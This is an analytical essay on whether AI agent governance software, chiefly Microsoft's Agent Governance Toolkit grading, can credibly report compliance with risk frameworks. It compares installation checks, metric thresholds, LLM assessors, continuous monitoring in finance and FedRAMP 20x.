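# Can an AI system's own tooling credibly report its risk framework compliance?

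## What makes a compliance report credible

A compliance report states how far an organisation, product or system meets a set of requirements. Companies have long written these reports about their accounts and computer security, and they now write them about AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as sending a payment or editing a file, often without a person approving each step. Several companies supply software that governs agents by intercepting their attempted actions, and some of it also grades the result.

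Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists compliance grading among the functions of the toolkit, a free package that the company released in April 2026. The tutorial for that function, Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation*, shows an example result from the verification command, with "Grade: A", "Coverage: 100%", and a line reporting that ten out of ten controls are present. The tool also makes a coloured badge for the project's public page. In November 2026 Microsoft also presented a compliance dashboard for Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes the dashboard as confirming that controls are "assigned, in place, and holding" across all of a customer's agents.

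Suppose a firm sells an agent that tidies shared folders. The firm sends its Grade A compliance report to a hospital deciding whether to give the agent access to patient records, an insurer pricing a policy against data loss, and a regulator deciding whether to look further. None of them can inspect the firm's systems. How much should the grade affect their decisions?

### What the grade counts

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a risk. The folder-tidying agent might run under one simple control, a rule that blocks it from deleting files. A risk framework is a published list of risks or requirements against which someone assesses a system. The toolkit's documentation covers five that recur throughout AI compliance:

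- The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, drew up with input from more than 100 contributors, lists ten risks specific to agents, such as tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, gives organisations a voluntary structure for governing AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation directs its work with AI.
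- SOC 2 is a type of report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters.
- The EU AI Act is a European Union law whose requirements, human oversight among them, depend on how risky a system is.

Of these, only the OWASP list deals specifically with agents. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) observes that existing governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, assume that a human operator reviews the system's outputs, whereas an agent takes a series of consequential actions on its own. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says that an assessment of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore be partial and needs to be supplemented with a purpose-built framework. A report can thus show full compliance with a framework that wasn't designed for agents and still leave out much of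 what the agent does.

A control mapping is a table that states which control is meant to address which category of a framework. The rule against deleting files would most naturally be matched with OWASP's tool misuse category, but that is a judgement, and the people who write these tables judge differently. For tool misuse, Microsoft's launch post names sandboxing and a security gateway, while its tutorial checks for a component called ToolAliasRegistry. *Security Framework Coverage*, from the security company Lakera, names the detection of dangerous deviations and a list of allowed and forbidden tools. Lakera's table also has a column for what the customer still has to do, which for this category is strict tool scoping and input validation, and the product would look more complete without that column.

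The coverage score is the share of a framework's categories for which the report lists a mapped control as present. In the toolkit, 90% is enough for an A. The denominator involves a choice, since the grading tool checks ten controls but Microsoft's *Compliance*, the index of the toolkit's framework mappings, counts eleven agentic risks. The numerator can also overstate coverage. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), which models companies whose employees use their own AI accounts at work, separates nominal coverage from coverage that the company can enforce. It sets the enforceable part at a quarter of the nominal figure because the company does not own the accounts, so nominal coverage of about 92% becomes enforceable coverage of 23%.

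A control can be in place and still be useless, either because it was badly designed or because it wasn't working. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether a control would address the risk if it worked as intended. A rule that blocks an agent's delete command but lets it overwrite a patient record with an empty file is badly designed, because the record can be lost even when the rule works as written. Operating effectiveness is whether the control did work throughout the period the report covers. If the rule also blocked overwriting, but an engineer switched it off for a data migration in March and forgot to turn it back on until May, the records would have been unprotected for two months despite the sound design.

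In both cases the software stays installed, so a tool that looks for installed software reports the rule as present. The toolkit's basic mode does this. Microsoft says that "10/10 controls present" means every risk has a matching component "installed and importable". A stricter mode also examines records from the running system.

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by the evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. For the deletion rule, these would mean asking the engineer whether the rule is on, watching the agent at work, reading the policy file and the log of blocked actions, and ordering the agent to delete a test file to see whether the block holds. Under the standard, inquiry alone is not sufficient. The basic check fits badly anywhere on this scale because it inspects the package that could hold a rule and does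 not exercise any control.

### Who makes the report, and who relies on it

The same compliance statement deserves more or less trust depending on who, if anyone, assessed it. A vocabulary standard from ISO (2020) classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the provider or anyone it controls, including an outside consultant hired to run its internal audit. A second-party assessment comes from a party with a user's interest in the system, a group in which ISO includes both buyers and regulators who protect the public. A third-party assessment comes from a party that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the system. A claim with no assessment behind it deserves less trust than any of these.

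| Kind of report | Example with the deletion rule | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The firm's website states that its agent cannot delete files | Prospective buyers, early in their search |
| Self-assessment (first party) | The firm, or a tool it runs, checks the rule and reports the result | The firm's engineers, risk committee and board; outsiders who have nothing better |
| Customer's check (second party) | The hospital orders the agent to delete a test file before it signs | The hospital |
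| Audit attestation (third party) | An independent practitioner tests the rule and signs a conclusion on the firm's claim | Customers, business partners and regulators who cannot test the agent themselves |

According to StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a supplier may customarily test and inspect its product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party may certify it.

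In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard report for agents in banks, with three levels of assurance that determine what the bank may claim. At the lowest level, software compiles the report from the bank's documents and settings without running anything, so the bank may say only what it believes it has deployed. If the bank then tests its own agent, it may add that no critical control failed under the conditions it tested. At the top level, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests, and the bank may say that someone else did the testing. The report lists results separately, without a composite score. The researchers argue that everyone who relies on such an agent, from the bank's board to its customers and examiners, currently depends on the bank's description of itself.

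A grade A from an installation check is a light self-assessment, though the vocabulary can obscure this. The toolkit calls its output file a "GovernanceAttestation", which Microsoft defines as a signed, timestamped compliance claim. Accountants distinguish between a claim and an attestation. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, explains that a type 2 SOC 2 report contains a written assertion by management and a separate auditor's opinion on that assertion, with a description of the auditor's tests and their results. Both the assertion and the opinion cover the design of the controls and their operation throughout a stated period. Unlike a public badge, the report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it.

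Microsoft's index page describes the company's mappings as internal self-assessments, "not third-party certifications", and Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* tells organisations to make their own assessments with qualified auditors. But readers who see only the badge will miss both warnings.

### Credibility as evidential weight

The hospital learns something from a Grade A only so far as a bad agent would have failed to get one. That gives credibility a workable definition. The evidential weight of a report is the chance of that report if the system is sound, divided by its chance if the system is unsound:

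evidential weight = P(report | sound) ÷ P(report | unsound)

A compliance report's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the controls are sound divided by the probability of getting it if they are not. Controls are sound if they suit the risks and worked throughout the period the report covers. Readers update their belief by multiplying their prior odds that the controls are sound by the report's weight, so a weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

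Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 of 200 agents are sound, so a reader who knows nothing else gives each a 50% chance of being sound. A lenient tool gives an A to 98 of the sound agents and 90 of the unsound ones. An A from this tool raises the chance that an agent is sound to only about 52% (98 of 188). Its weight, the ratio of the two pass rates, is roughly 1.09. A stricter tool gives an A to the same 98 sound agents but to only 10 unsound ones. Its A raises the chance to about 91% (98 of 108), and its weight is 9.8. The tools differ only in how often they pass unsound agents, and a report on a single agent doesn't include that rate.

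The starting estimate also matters. An insurer who starts at 20%, perhaps because the firm lost a client's data last year, ends at about 71% after an A from the stricter tool and at 21% after an A from the lenient one.

A bad grade from the lenient tool is more informative than a good one. The tool withholds its A from 2 sound agents and 10 unsound ones, so an agent that misses the A has only a 17% chance of being sound. A firm may therefore have good reason to run such a check on itself and fix what is missing, but the hospital has little reason to be reassured by a pass. Similarly, the PCAOB recognises that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

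Repetition alone does not add weight either. A reader may multiply the weights of two reports only if their errors tend to have unrelated causes. When one installation puts all ten components in place, ten ticks are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Running the same check every hour for a year shows that the components stayed installed, but not whether the deletion rule covers overwriting.

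A report can be less credible because its test measures the wrong thing, even if everyone involved is honest. The lenient tool in the example might be perfectly accurate about what it looks for, but unsound agents pass because what it looks for has little to do with soundness.

A report also becomes less credible if the reporter shades the result, even without forging anything. The firm can leave its worst agent out of scope, rerun a test until it passes, or count a shorter list of controls than the framework suggests. In the example of the stricter tool, if half of the firms whose agents miss the A find some way to report one anyway, 99 sound agents and 55 unsound ones carry an A. The reader's belief that an agent with an A is sound then drops from 91% to about 64%, although the test is as good as before.

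A compliance report can be biased or rest on a bad test, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. If an independent auditor merely confirms that ten components are installed, the bias is gone but the test is still bad. The PCAOB's rule for auditors who want to use other people's work covers both problems. They should not use the work of people who have little objectivity or little competence, however strong those people are in the other respect.

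People hold four competing views on what would make an agent's compliance report credible. Advocates of automated monitoring hold that software which continually tests controls gives good enough evidence, even when the assessed firm runs it. Critics of coverage scores regard them as box-ticking, because an installed control may be badly designed or switched off. Supporters of technical proof want cryptographic evidence, in particular tamper-evident logs and hardware-signed statements of which code a machine loaded, so that an outsider can check a self-report without trusting the reporter. Others accept only independent verification, by a party that neither built nor runs the system and gains nothing from a good grade.

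## How software turns controls into a compliance score

Compliance programs examine different things. One may search a machine for installed software, while another runs the AI system on test data or reads documents the company has uploaded. Any of them can produce a percentage, but the percentage alone doesn't show what the program examined.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a convenient main example because its *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* gives the whole calculation, including the rounding.

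### From installed components to a letter grade

The toolkit's verifier has a list of ten controls, whose names differ from those on OWASP's published list. Each control is matched with a Python module, which is a file of code that programs can load, or import, and a component that the module should contain. For prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, the component is PolicyInterceptor. For insufficient logging, it is AuditChain.

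In basic mode, the verifier imports each module and looks for the component's name in it. If it finds the name, it counts the control as present. If the import fails or the name is absent, it marks the control as missing and goes on to the next one.

The ten components come from three packages. Four are in Agent OS, which checks an agent's actions against rules, and five are in AgentMesh, which handles identity and trust between agents. The remaining one, for supply chain integrity, is in the compliance package with the verifier, so it is present whenever the check can run. A firm that installs whole packages can therefore get only four results: one component with the compliance package alone, five if it adds Agent OS, six if it adds AgentMesh, and ten if it adds both. The full installation should score ten out of ten before anyone has written a rule for the agent to follow.

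The verifier then turns the count into a percentage:

coverage = floor(controls present ÷ controls checked × 100)

Floor means rounding down to a whole number. This makes no difference with ten controls, but it can with 29. For example, 26 out of 29 is 89.66%, which is rounded down to 89%, a B, whereas ordinary rounding would have given 90%, an A.

The grade, the badge and a separate "passed" flag all come from the same count, but they change at different thresholds. Microsoft publishes a sample script that uses the grade to determine whether an agent is deployed.

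| Components present | Coverage | Grade | "Passed" flag | Badge colour | Sample deployment script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | A | True | Bright green | Goes ahead |
| 9 | 90% | A | False | Yellow | Goes ahead |
| 8 | 80% | B | False | Yellow | Asks for review, goes ahead |
| 7 | 70% | C | False | Red | Asks for review, goes ahead |
| 6 | 60% | D | False | Red | Stops |
| 5 | 50% | F | False | Red | Stops |

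An agent with nine of the ten controls gets an A, but the flag is false because it requires every control, and the command-line tool returns the code that other programs treat as a failure. All ten controls have equal weight, so the agent gets an A whether the missing one is logging, identity or the defence against prompt injection. For a B or a C, the sample script prints that the result needs review and, on the next line, that the agent is clear for deployment. A longer sample that chains several checks stops only at an F, so an agent missing four of the ten components goes on to the next check.

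The badge is a web image whose address contains the percentage and the colour, so a project could display "100%" without running the verifier. The full record is a text file that other programs can read. It contains the ten results, the grade, the software versions, the operating system and the time. It also includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If someone edits the contents, the hash no longer matches.

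Microsoft's example record has no field for the agent or the company. In the longer sample, the agent's name appears only in the record's filename. Another sample, for GitHub's automation service, installs the toolkit on a build machine, runs the verifier and stores the record as evidence of compliance. None of the steps shown starts or inspects an agent. If the folder-tidying firm copied that sample and sent the result to the hospital, the record would describe a build machine where a script had just installed the toolkit.

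The same ten results also count towards five other mappings. For the EU AI Act, Microsoft cites the controls on prompt injection, excessive agency and behavioural anomalies. For the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it cites those on prompt injection, logging and identity. It also lists "data processing consent" as one of the things checked, but the test is still whether three components exist. AuditChain counts towards four of the five mappings.

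### A list that the assessed firm can change

Users can give the verifier their own list of controls, which Microsoft presents as a way to cover an organisation's own components, such as a scanner for personal data. The custom list evidently replaces the standard one, because Microsoft notes that an empty list leaves no controls to check.

Suppose the folder-tidying firm has seven of the ten standard components, which gives it 70% and a C. It could drop the three missing ones from the list and score seven out of seven, earning an A and a bright green badge. Or it could keep all ten and add twenty controls it knows it has, scoring 27 out of 30, which is 90% and also an A. A longer list also allows more gaps, since a firm can get an A with one control missing from a list of ten or five missing from a list of fifty.

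A firm can have an honest reason to change the list of controls. If its agent never communicates with other agents, for example, it has a fair argument for leaving out a control on trust between them. The record names every control that the verifier checked, so a reader who has the file and knows the standard ten can see the change and ask about it, but the badge alone doesn't show it. The verifier also checks custom controls by looking for a component's name, so an empty component called PIIScanner would count as a scanner for personal data.

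### Evidence that the deployment supplies

In evidence mode, the verifier also reads a manifest, a file that describes the running deployment. The manifest lists the loaded policy files, the tools available to the agent, the destination of the audit log, the state of the agent's identity and the package versions. It also records whether the policies contain a deny rule or deny everything they don't expressly allow.

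This could catch problems that the import check misses. If an engineer switched off the deletion rule in March by unloading its policy file, a manifest made in April would lack that file. A reader of the tool list might also notice that the agent can overwrite files, and ask whether a rule against deletion is enough. But the verifier's user chooses which manifest to submit, and one made in February would still list the policy file. The manifest also records where the log is sent but not what it contains, so it can't show that the rule ever blocked anything.

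The firm's own deployment emits the manifest, so the firm controls the code that writes the evidence. Microsoft's instructions don't tie the manifest to a particular agent or date. A strict option makes the check fail if the runtime evidence is missing or weak, but the tutorial doesn't define "weak". An insurer told that an agent passed in strict mode therefore knows that there was some evidence, but not what standard it met.

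Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* describes a more demanding approach, in which compliance assessments draw on audit entries that record what an agent tried to do, when it tried, and whether the policies allowed it. A year of such entries is much closer to evidence of operating effectiveness than a single snapshot, provided the log is complete. Under the draft, however, a busy system may lose events, because the software discards the oldest event waiting for export when the queue reaches its limit (1,024 by default). The draft calls for a count of the discarded events, and an assessor would want to see that count before accepting a log with no recorded violations as evidence that none occurred.

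The toolkit has a separate program for deciding whether an agent may move from experimental to beta, and from beta to stable. An agent must pass six gates to reach beta and nine to reach stable. The gates include automated tests that cover at least 80% of the code, no critical vulnerabilities, and two peer reviews. To reach stable, the agent must also have met its service target for seven days.

The caller supplies the values, and the program compares them with the thresholds without measuring anything itself. In the longer of Microsoft's samples, the values are constants written into the script: 87.5% test coverage, no vulnerabilities and three reviews. Unless someone edits those lines, the script approves the next agent on the same numbers. Microsoft also shows how to add a gate for a minimum compliance grade. The caller supplies both the agent's grade and the required minimum, and enters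 an A in the example.

A careful firm would connect the gates to its vulnerability scanner and test reports, so that every agent had to meet the same thresholds with real figures. An outsider can't tell from an approval whether the firm did so. An agent may also keep the "stable" label after its figures get worse, because the program doesn't allow a move from stable back to beta. The only other status available is "deprecated", which is permanent.

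### What later versions changed

The formula has stayed the same in the releases since April. Microsoft's *Agent Governance*, the toolkit's page on the Python package index, lists the same commands for the grade, coverage and badge in version 4.1.0 and still describes the software as a public preview. Microsoft's *Releases* dates that version to 9 June 2026 and lists no change to the grading. Version 4.0.0, released a week earlier, merged 45 Python packages into five and put the policy engine, audit functions and identity system into one of them, which makes a middling score less likely.

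The release notes also show how little an import check reveals about the code it finds. In April, Microsoft named execution rings, which limit what an agent's code may do, as its answer to the risk of unexpected code execution. The May release notes for version 3.6.0 describe privilege rings as "previously stubs" that now enforce real boundaries. A stub is a placeholder with the right name and little or no working code. The rings are not among the verifier's ten components, but an import check would have marked them as present both before and after the change.

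Microsoft has the means for a more direct test, but the grading formula gives no credit for such tests. The company has introduced the Agent Control Specification, a common way to write rules that apply at eight points in an agent's run, and says the toolkit's next version will adopt it. The announcement includes a short program in which an email agent tries to write to someone outside the company, and the program checks that the answer is "deny". This tests the rule by triggering it, much as the hospital would by ordering the agent to delete a test file.

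The compliance dashboard that Microsoft presented for Foundry in November draws on the settings of live systems, whereas the toolkit's basic mode needs no live system. A customer's administrators write policies, such as allowing agents to use only approved models or contact only certain outside addresses, and the dashboard shows which deployed agents and models violate each policy. The customer still chooses the policies, and the fact that protection against malicious prompts is turned on doesn't show how well it works. Microsoft offers separate tools for testing that, including one that attacks an agent to find its failures.

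### Measuring the system against a threshold

A program can also compute something about the AI system and compare the result with a limit. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues do this with OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. This NIST format records controls and test results in files that programs can read, and the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services requires it.

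The format lacked some properties that AI checks need, so the researchers defined 16 more. In their version, a control specifies a metric, a comparison and a threshold. One control in their example requires a disparate impact of at least 0.8 between men and women. Disparate impact is the rate at which one group gets a given outcome, divided by the rate for another group. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline. Other properties specify when the check runs, which risk it addresses, and whether a failure stops the work, raises a warning or is only logged.

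A compliance officer writes these controls in a file, and a developer adds two calls to the program that trains the model. During training, the software looks up each metric in a library of 104 functions, computes it from the data or from the model's predictions, and compares it with the threshold. It also stores hashes of the data and the model, along with a list of the software in use. When a control fails, the software adds an entry to a list of repairs.

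The first test system was a credit scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. It had to meet five controls, three on the data before training and two on the model afterwards.

| Check | Stage | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Before training | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by gender | Before training | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
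| Disparate impact by age | Before training | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | After training | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the rate of positive predictions | After training | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

Microsoft's formula would score four passes out of five as 80%, a B. Here the results stay separate, and the failed age control stops training if the policy file marks it as blocking. Readers can also see that the age result missed its limit by a wide margin, which a pass/fail list would not show.

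The figures also show the policy author's choices. The limit for age is 0.50, far looser than the 0.80 for gender. There is no age check after training, although the data had failed one. The researchers adjusted the training data to reduce the difference between men and women, and they write that a later round would deal with age before the system went on the market.

One of the passes is also uncertain. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a gender ratio of 0.818, just above the minimum, but they also report positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. The ratio of those rates is 0.787, which would fail. They don't reconcile the two figures, which may come from different parts of the data or from different definitions of a positive outcome. Either way, the system passes or fails depending on a choice that isn't visible in the reported "pass". The researchers checked their output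 against NIST's official template for the format, but a file with either figure could satisfy that template.

Three of the new properties are meant to discourage arbitrary thresholds. The author should use them to cite a source for the threshold, state how much remaining risk is acceptable, and point to a record of who took part in the decision. An author can still choose a lenient threshold and justify it badly, but an auditor then has a specific justification to challenge.

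In the second test, the researchers measured how well an existing model outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans of patients of different ages and genders. The software produced 37 measurements, but the paper reports none of their values. The test shows that the software can work with a very different kind of system, but not whether that system met its requirements. Neither test involved a language model or an agent, and the design covers only the period before a system goes on sale. The paper discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

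The hospital would learn more from this kind of check than from a list of installed components, because the software computes the result from the system's own data or output, and anyone with the same data and code can repeat the calculation. For the folder-tidying agent, the check might have the agent tidy test folders a thousand times and count the lost files. The hospital would still have to trust that the test folders resembled its own and that the firm hadn't changed the agent since the test.

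### Benchmarks mapped to legal requirements

Another design starts from a law. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the principles behind the EU AI Act into 18 technical requirements for language models and links them to existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The framework converts a model's benchmark results into scores between 0 and 1. The researchers tested 12 prominent models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as shortcomings in the benchmarks.

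The suite tests how a model answers questions. Its score measures compliance only if those questions capture what the law requires, which is a large assumption when a broad legal duty is reduced to a few hundred test items. The suite also tests the model without the product built around it. Two firms that build folder-tidying agents on the same model would start from the same score, even if only one of them had a rule against deleting files, so the score would not help a hospital choose between the two agents.

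### Language models as assessors

Many requirements can't be checked with a numerical measurement. To judge whether a firm has a workable plan for handling incidents, for example, an assessor usually reads the plan, and a language model can do some of that reading. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes an audit agent with a library of 30 controls. The agent requests evidence on each control, reads the documents the organisation submits and gives a score from 0 to 5, which a person can override. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, select and rank the controls for each type of deployment, so the choice of questions doesn't vary between runs.

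While building the library, Bhaladhare found that three risks in OWASP's top ten for applications built on language models have no dedicated subcategory in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These risks are leaks of the developer's hidden instructions, weaknesses in the numerical indexes from which such applications retrieve text, and unlimited consumption of computing resources. Bhaladhare combined existing requirements into three new controls to cover them. A program that works only from NIST's subcategories could report full coverage without including a question specifically about any of these risks.

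Bhaladhare tested the agent on three invented organisations with low, moderate and high maturity. Their compliance scores were 23%, 33% and 71%, in the expected order. Two people then independently assessed the same evidence for 30 controls per organisation, or 90 in total. They agreed with each other on 65 of the 90 (72.2%), and the model's assessments matched the human consensus on 73 (81.1%).

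These figures don't show that the model did better than the people, because the consensus was built from the assessors' own answers. Each assessor will therefore tend to agree with the consensus more often than with the other assessor. If the two people settled each of their 25 disagreements by adopting one of their two answers, they matched the consensus on average 86.1% of the time, which is better than the model. If they often settled on a score in between, their figure would be lower. The model's result is still respectable, and the task leaves a lot of room for judgement, since two people with the same documents disagreed on more than a quarter of the controls.

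The agreement rate also leaves out the direction of the errors, which affects how strongly a good score supports compliance. Suppose each assessment was a pass or fail, the human consensus was always right, and 45 of the 90 controls deserved to pass. The model made 17 errors. If all 17 were undeserved passes, the model passed every sound control and 17 of the 45 unsound ones, so a sound control was about 2.6 times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If the errors split evenly between undeserved passes and undeserved failures, it was about 4.3 times as likely. If all 17 were undeserved failures, no unsound control passed, and a pass would be very strong evidence. The agreement rate is 81.1% in all three cases. Bhaladhare's abstract mentions two specific calibration gaps, which the human assessors confirmed. A buyer of such a tool should ask whether its gaps produce undeserved passes or undeserved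 failures.

Newer models may well agree with human assessors more often. But when assessors disagree this much among themselves, their consensus is a poor measure of a model that is better than they are. Such tests also measure only how well a model assesses written evidence. Bhaladhare wrote the evidence for fictional organisations. For AIReg-Bench (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act, legal experts labelled 120 excerpts of technical documentation that a language model had written about fictional systems. Because neither test used documents about real systems, neither can measure how often a model accepts a well-written description of a control that someone has switched off.

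## The case for automated self-reporting: continuous monitoring in finance and security

Advocates of automated self-reporting argue that a yearly audit can miss temporary failures. Suppose an auditor visits the folder-tidying firm every June. The engineer who switched off the deletion rule in March turned it back on in May, so the auditor finds it working. An auditor who has to cover the whole year will also check some earlier dates, but five random dates would miss a two-month gap about 40% of the time. A program that tested the rule every night would have raised an alarm within a day.

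Written evidence of compliance goes out of date. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes how cloud companies traditionally win approval to serve US agencies. The company writes a security plan, often 800 or 1,000 pages long, and an assessor checks it once a year while engineers keep changing the system. A firm can also make its written evidence look better than its usual practice, because it chooses when to take each screenshot and can tidy its records the week before a scheduled audit.

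Agents also act quickly, and Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a fleet of them produces more requests for approval than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer may also see only the latest step. Reading a database and sending an email are each usually harmless, but an agent that reads patient records and then emails an outsider may have leaked them. Software can compare every proposed action with everything the agent did before it.

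Kaptein and colleagues want that comparison to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor who has the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the company's shared records can then rerun the check and confirm the decision. Two human reviewers might reach different decisions on the same case, and so might a language model run twice. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, but companies have run checks of this kind on their payments for decades.

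### How a company monitors its own payments

Continuous controls monitoring is software that tests controls automatically and often, in place of periodic manual checks. A typical rule in finance is that nobody may both create a supplier in the company's records and pay that supplier. An employee who could do both might invent a supplier and send the money to a private account. The monitoring works in four steps:

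1. The company writes the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it. It has to decide, for instance, whether to forbid anyone from holding both permissions or only from using both on the same supplier. The first version finds the danger before any money moves, and the second finds actual cases.
2. A data feed copies the relevant records every night. Here they are the list of who created each supplier and the list of who released each payment.
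3. The program matches the two lists by supplier and compares the employee numbers. When the numbers are the same, it puts the payment in an exception queue.
4. Someone investigates. The employee may have created the supplier years ago, before moving to the payments team. The investigator either records an innocent explanation or gets the permissions corrected and the money back.

Accountants call such tests continuous auditing when auditors run them and continuous monitoring when managers do. The software can be identical, but different people write the rules and review the items it flags.

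### A sample of 25 against a test of all 10,000

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments in a year, and 20 of them break the rule. An auditor draws 25 payments at random. Each draw has about a 99.8% chance of landing on a good payment, so

P(the sample misses all 20) ≈ (1 − 20 ÷ 10,000)^25 ≈ 0.951

With a sample of 25, the auditor finds nothing wrong about 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching a bad payment, the auditor would have to examine nearly 1,400. A company with no bad payments always produces a clean sample of 25, and a company with 20 bad payments produces a clean sample 95.1% of the time, so a clean sample has an evidential weight of only about 1.05.

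This comparison is a little unfair to auditors, who use samples of about this size to find out whether a control fails often, and who also pick out large or odd payments on purpose. A clean sample of 25 rules out a failure rate above roughly 9% with 90% confidence. But the hospital would not accept an agent that destroyed 20 patient records in 10,000 actions, and a random sample of 25 actions would hardly ever include one of those 20.

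A program that compares every payment finds all 20 bad ones, as long as the data are complete and the rule fits the offence. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of the good payments, staff receive about 100 false alarms along with the 20 real cases, so only one alert in six is correct. Staff who have closed fifty false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next alert.

Full coverage also doesn't help against an offence that the rule can't detect. If an employee creates the false suppliers under a colleague's login, the employee numbers differ and the program reports no exceptions on any night. If half of all companies with bad payments had an employee who did this, a clean result from the program would have a weight of only 2.

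### From Bell Labs to Siemens

The first such system came from AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) describes how it helped AT&T's internal auditors examine large real-time systems that kept no paper records. The software extracted key measures from those systems and displayed them on a workstation for auditors to explore. The designers began with reports the systems already produced, because using them added little load. They planned to move later to monitoring the systems directly, which was more intrusive but would let auditors test much more.

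Miklos Vasarhelyi also took part in a later pilot at Siemens, which he, Michael Alles and two others reported in 2006 in *Continuous monitoring of business process controls*. The pilot's software ran separately from the company's main business system and could read its settings but not change them. The researchers concluded that far more of an audit can be turned into formal rules than people think, although they had to redesign parts of the audit to separate those rules from matters of judgement. They also found that floods of alarms were a critical problem, and their answer was to rank the alarms and send each kind to the person whose job it concerned.

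Both papers describe building a monitor and were written by people who believed in the idea. Neither was a trial comparing error rates with and without the monitor, but they do show that the method is workable in a large company. In both designs, the auditors who used the monitor did not run the business they were monitoring. They still worked for the company, so their findings were first-party assessments under ISO's classification.

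### The security version

Government security staff adopted the same idea. NIST's Special Publication 800-137, from 2011, describes how federal agencies should set up continuous monitoring of information security. "Continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so an agency might check a firewall every hour and a training programme every quarter. The agency chooses its measures and their frequency, collects and analyses the results, responds to them, and periodically reviews whether the monitoring is still adequate.

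Interagency Report 8011, which NIST began publishing in 2017, turns this into tests that software can run. For each control, an agency specifies a desired state, and a program compares it with the actual state. Any difference is a defect. If the desired state is a list of approved devices and a scan finds a laptop that isn't on the list, the laptop is a defect. NIST published a draft revision in 2025, and Teuscher quotes its reminder that the purpose of monitoring is to respond to risks, not merely to display results.

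The most ambitious version so far is FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting the cloud services that federal agencies use, announced the 20x route in March 2025, according to its *Timeline*. In place of most of the long security plan, a company shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators. Each indicator states an outcome, and the company decides how to measure it. The first pilot had seven indicators with 51 parts in total, and the programme aimed to automate validation of more than 80% of its requirements. Teuscher, who led several submissions to that pilot, says the work took one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on earlier audits.

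Letting companies choose their own measures makes some indicators harder to check automatically. In the first pilot, one indicator required companies to configure all their resources to limit network traffic in and out. In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), the corresponding item requires companies to review persistently whether their machines are "appropriately configured" to do so. A program can easily test compliance with the first version, but under the second, the company defines "appropriately" and someone else has to judge its definition. Another indicator calls for a company to show that its executives support its security goals, which a database query probably can't establish.

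FedRAMP has moved from pilots to regular operation. It published new rules in June 2026, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) scheduled the first full applications for August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules replace the low, moderate and high levels with classes B, C and D, and add an entry level, class A, for companies that plan to seek a higher class. The table combines the assessment rules with the counts Will (2026) gave on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

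| Class | Former level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications | Yearly independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new) | 7 | – | Optional |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 | Required |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 | Required |
| D | High | 0 | – | Required |

Perplexity, an AI search company, has the only full class C certification, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot one. Nearly 100 more products have begun the process. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older route in June 2027 and plans to retire the existing approvals by the end of 2028.

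### What outside assessors still do

FedRAMP 20x's rules for assessors suggest that a company's own software is not enough by itself. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies in the pilots to run their automated checks at least once every seven days, or every three under a stricter version of the rule, and to treat a breakdown of the checking process as a security weakness, just like a failed control. Assessors had to test whether the checks were effective, complete and intact, and whether they covered everything in the service. They could rely on screenshots only to find out whether the process that made them was reliable.

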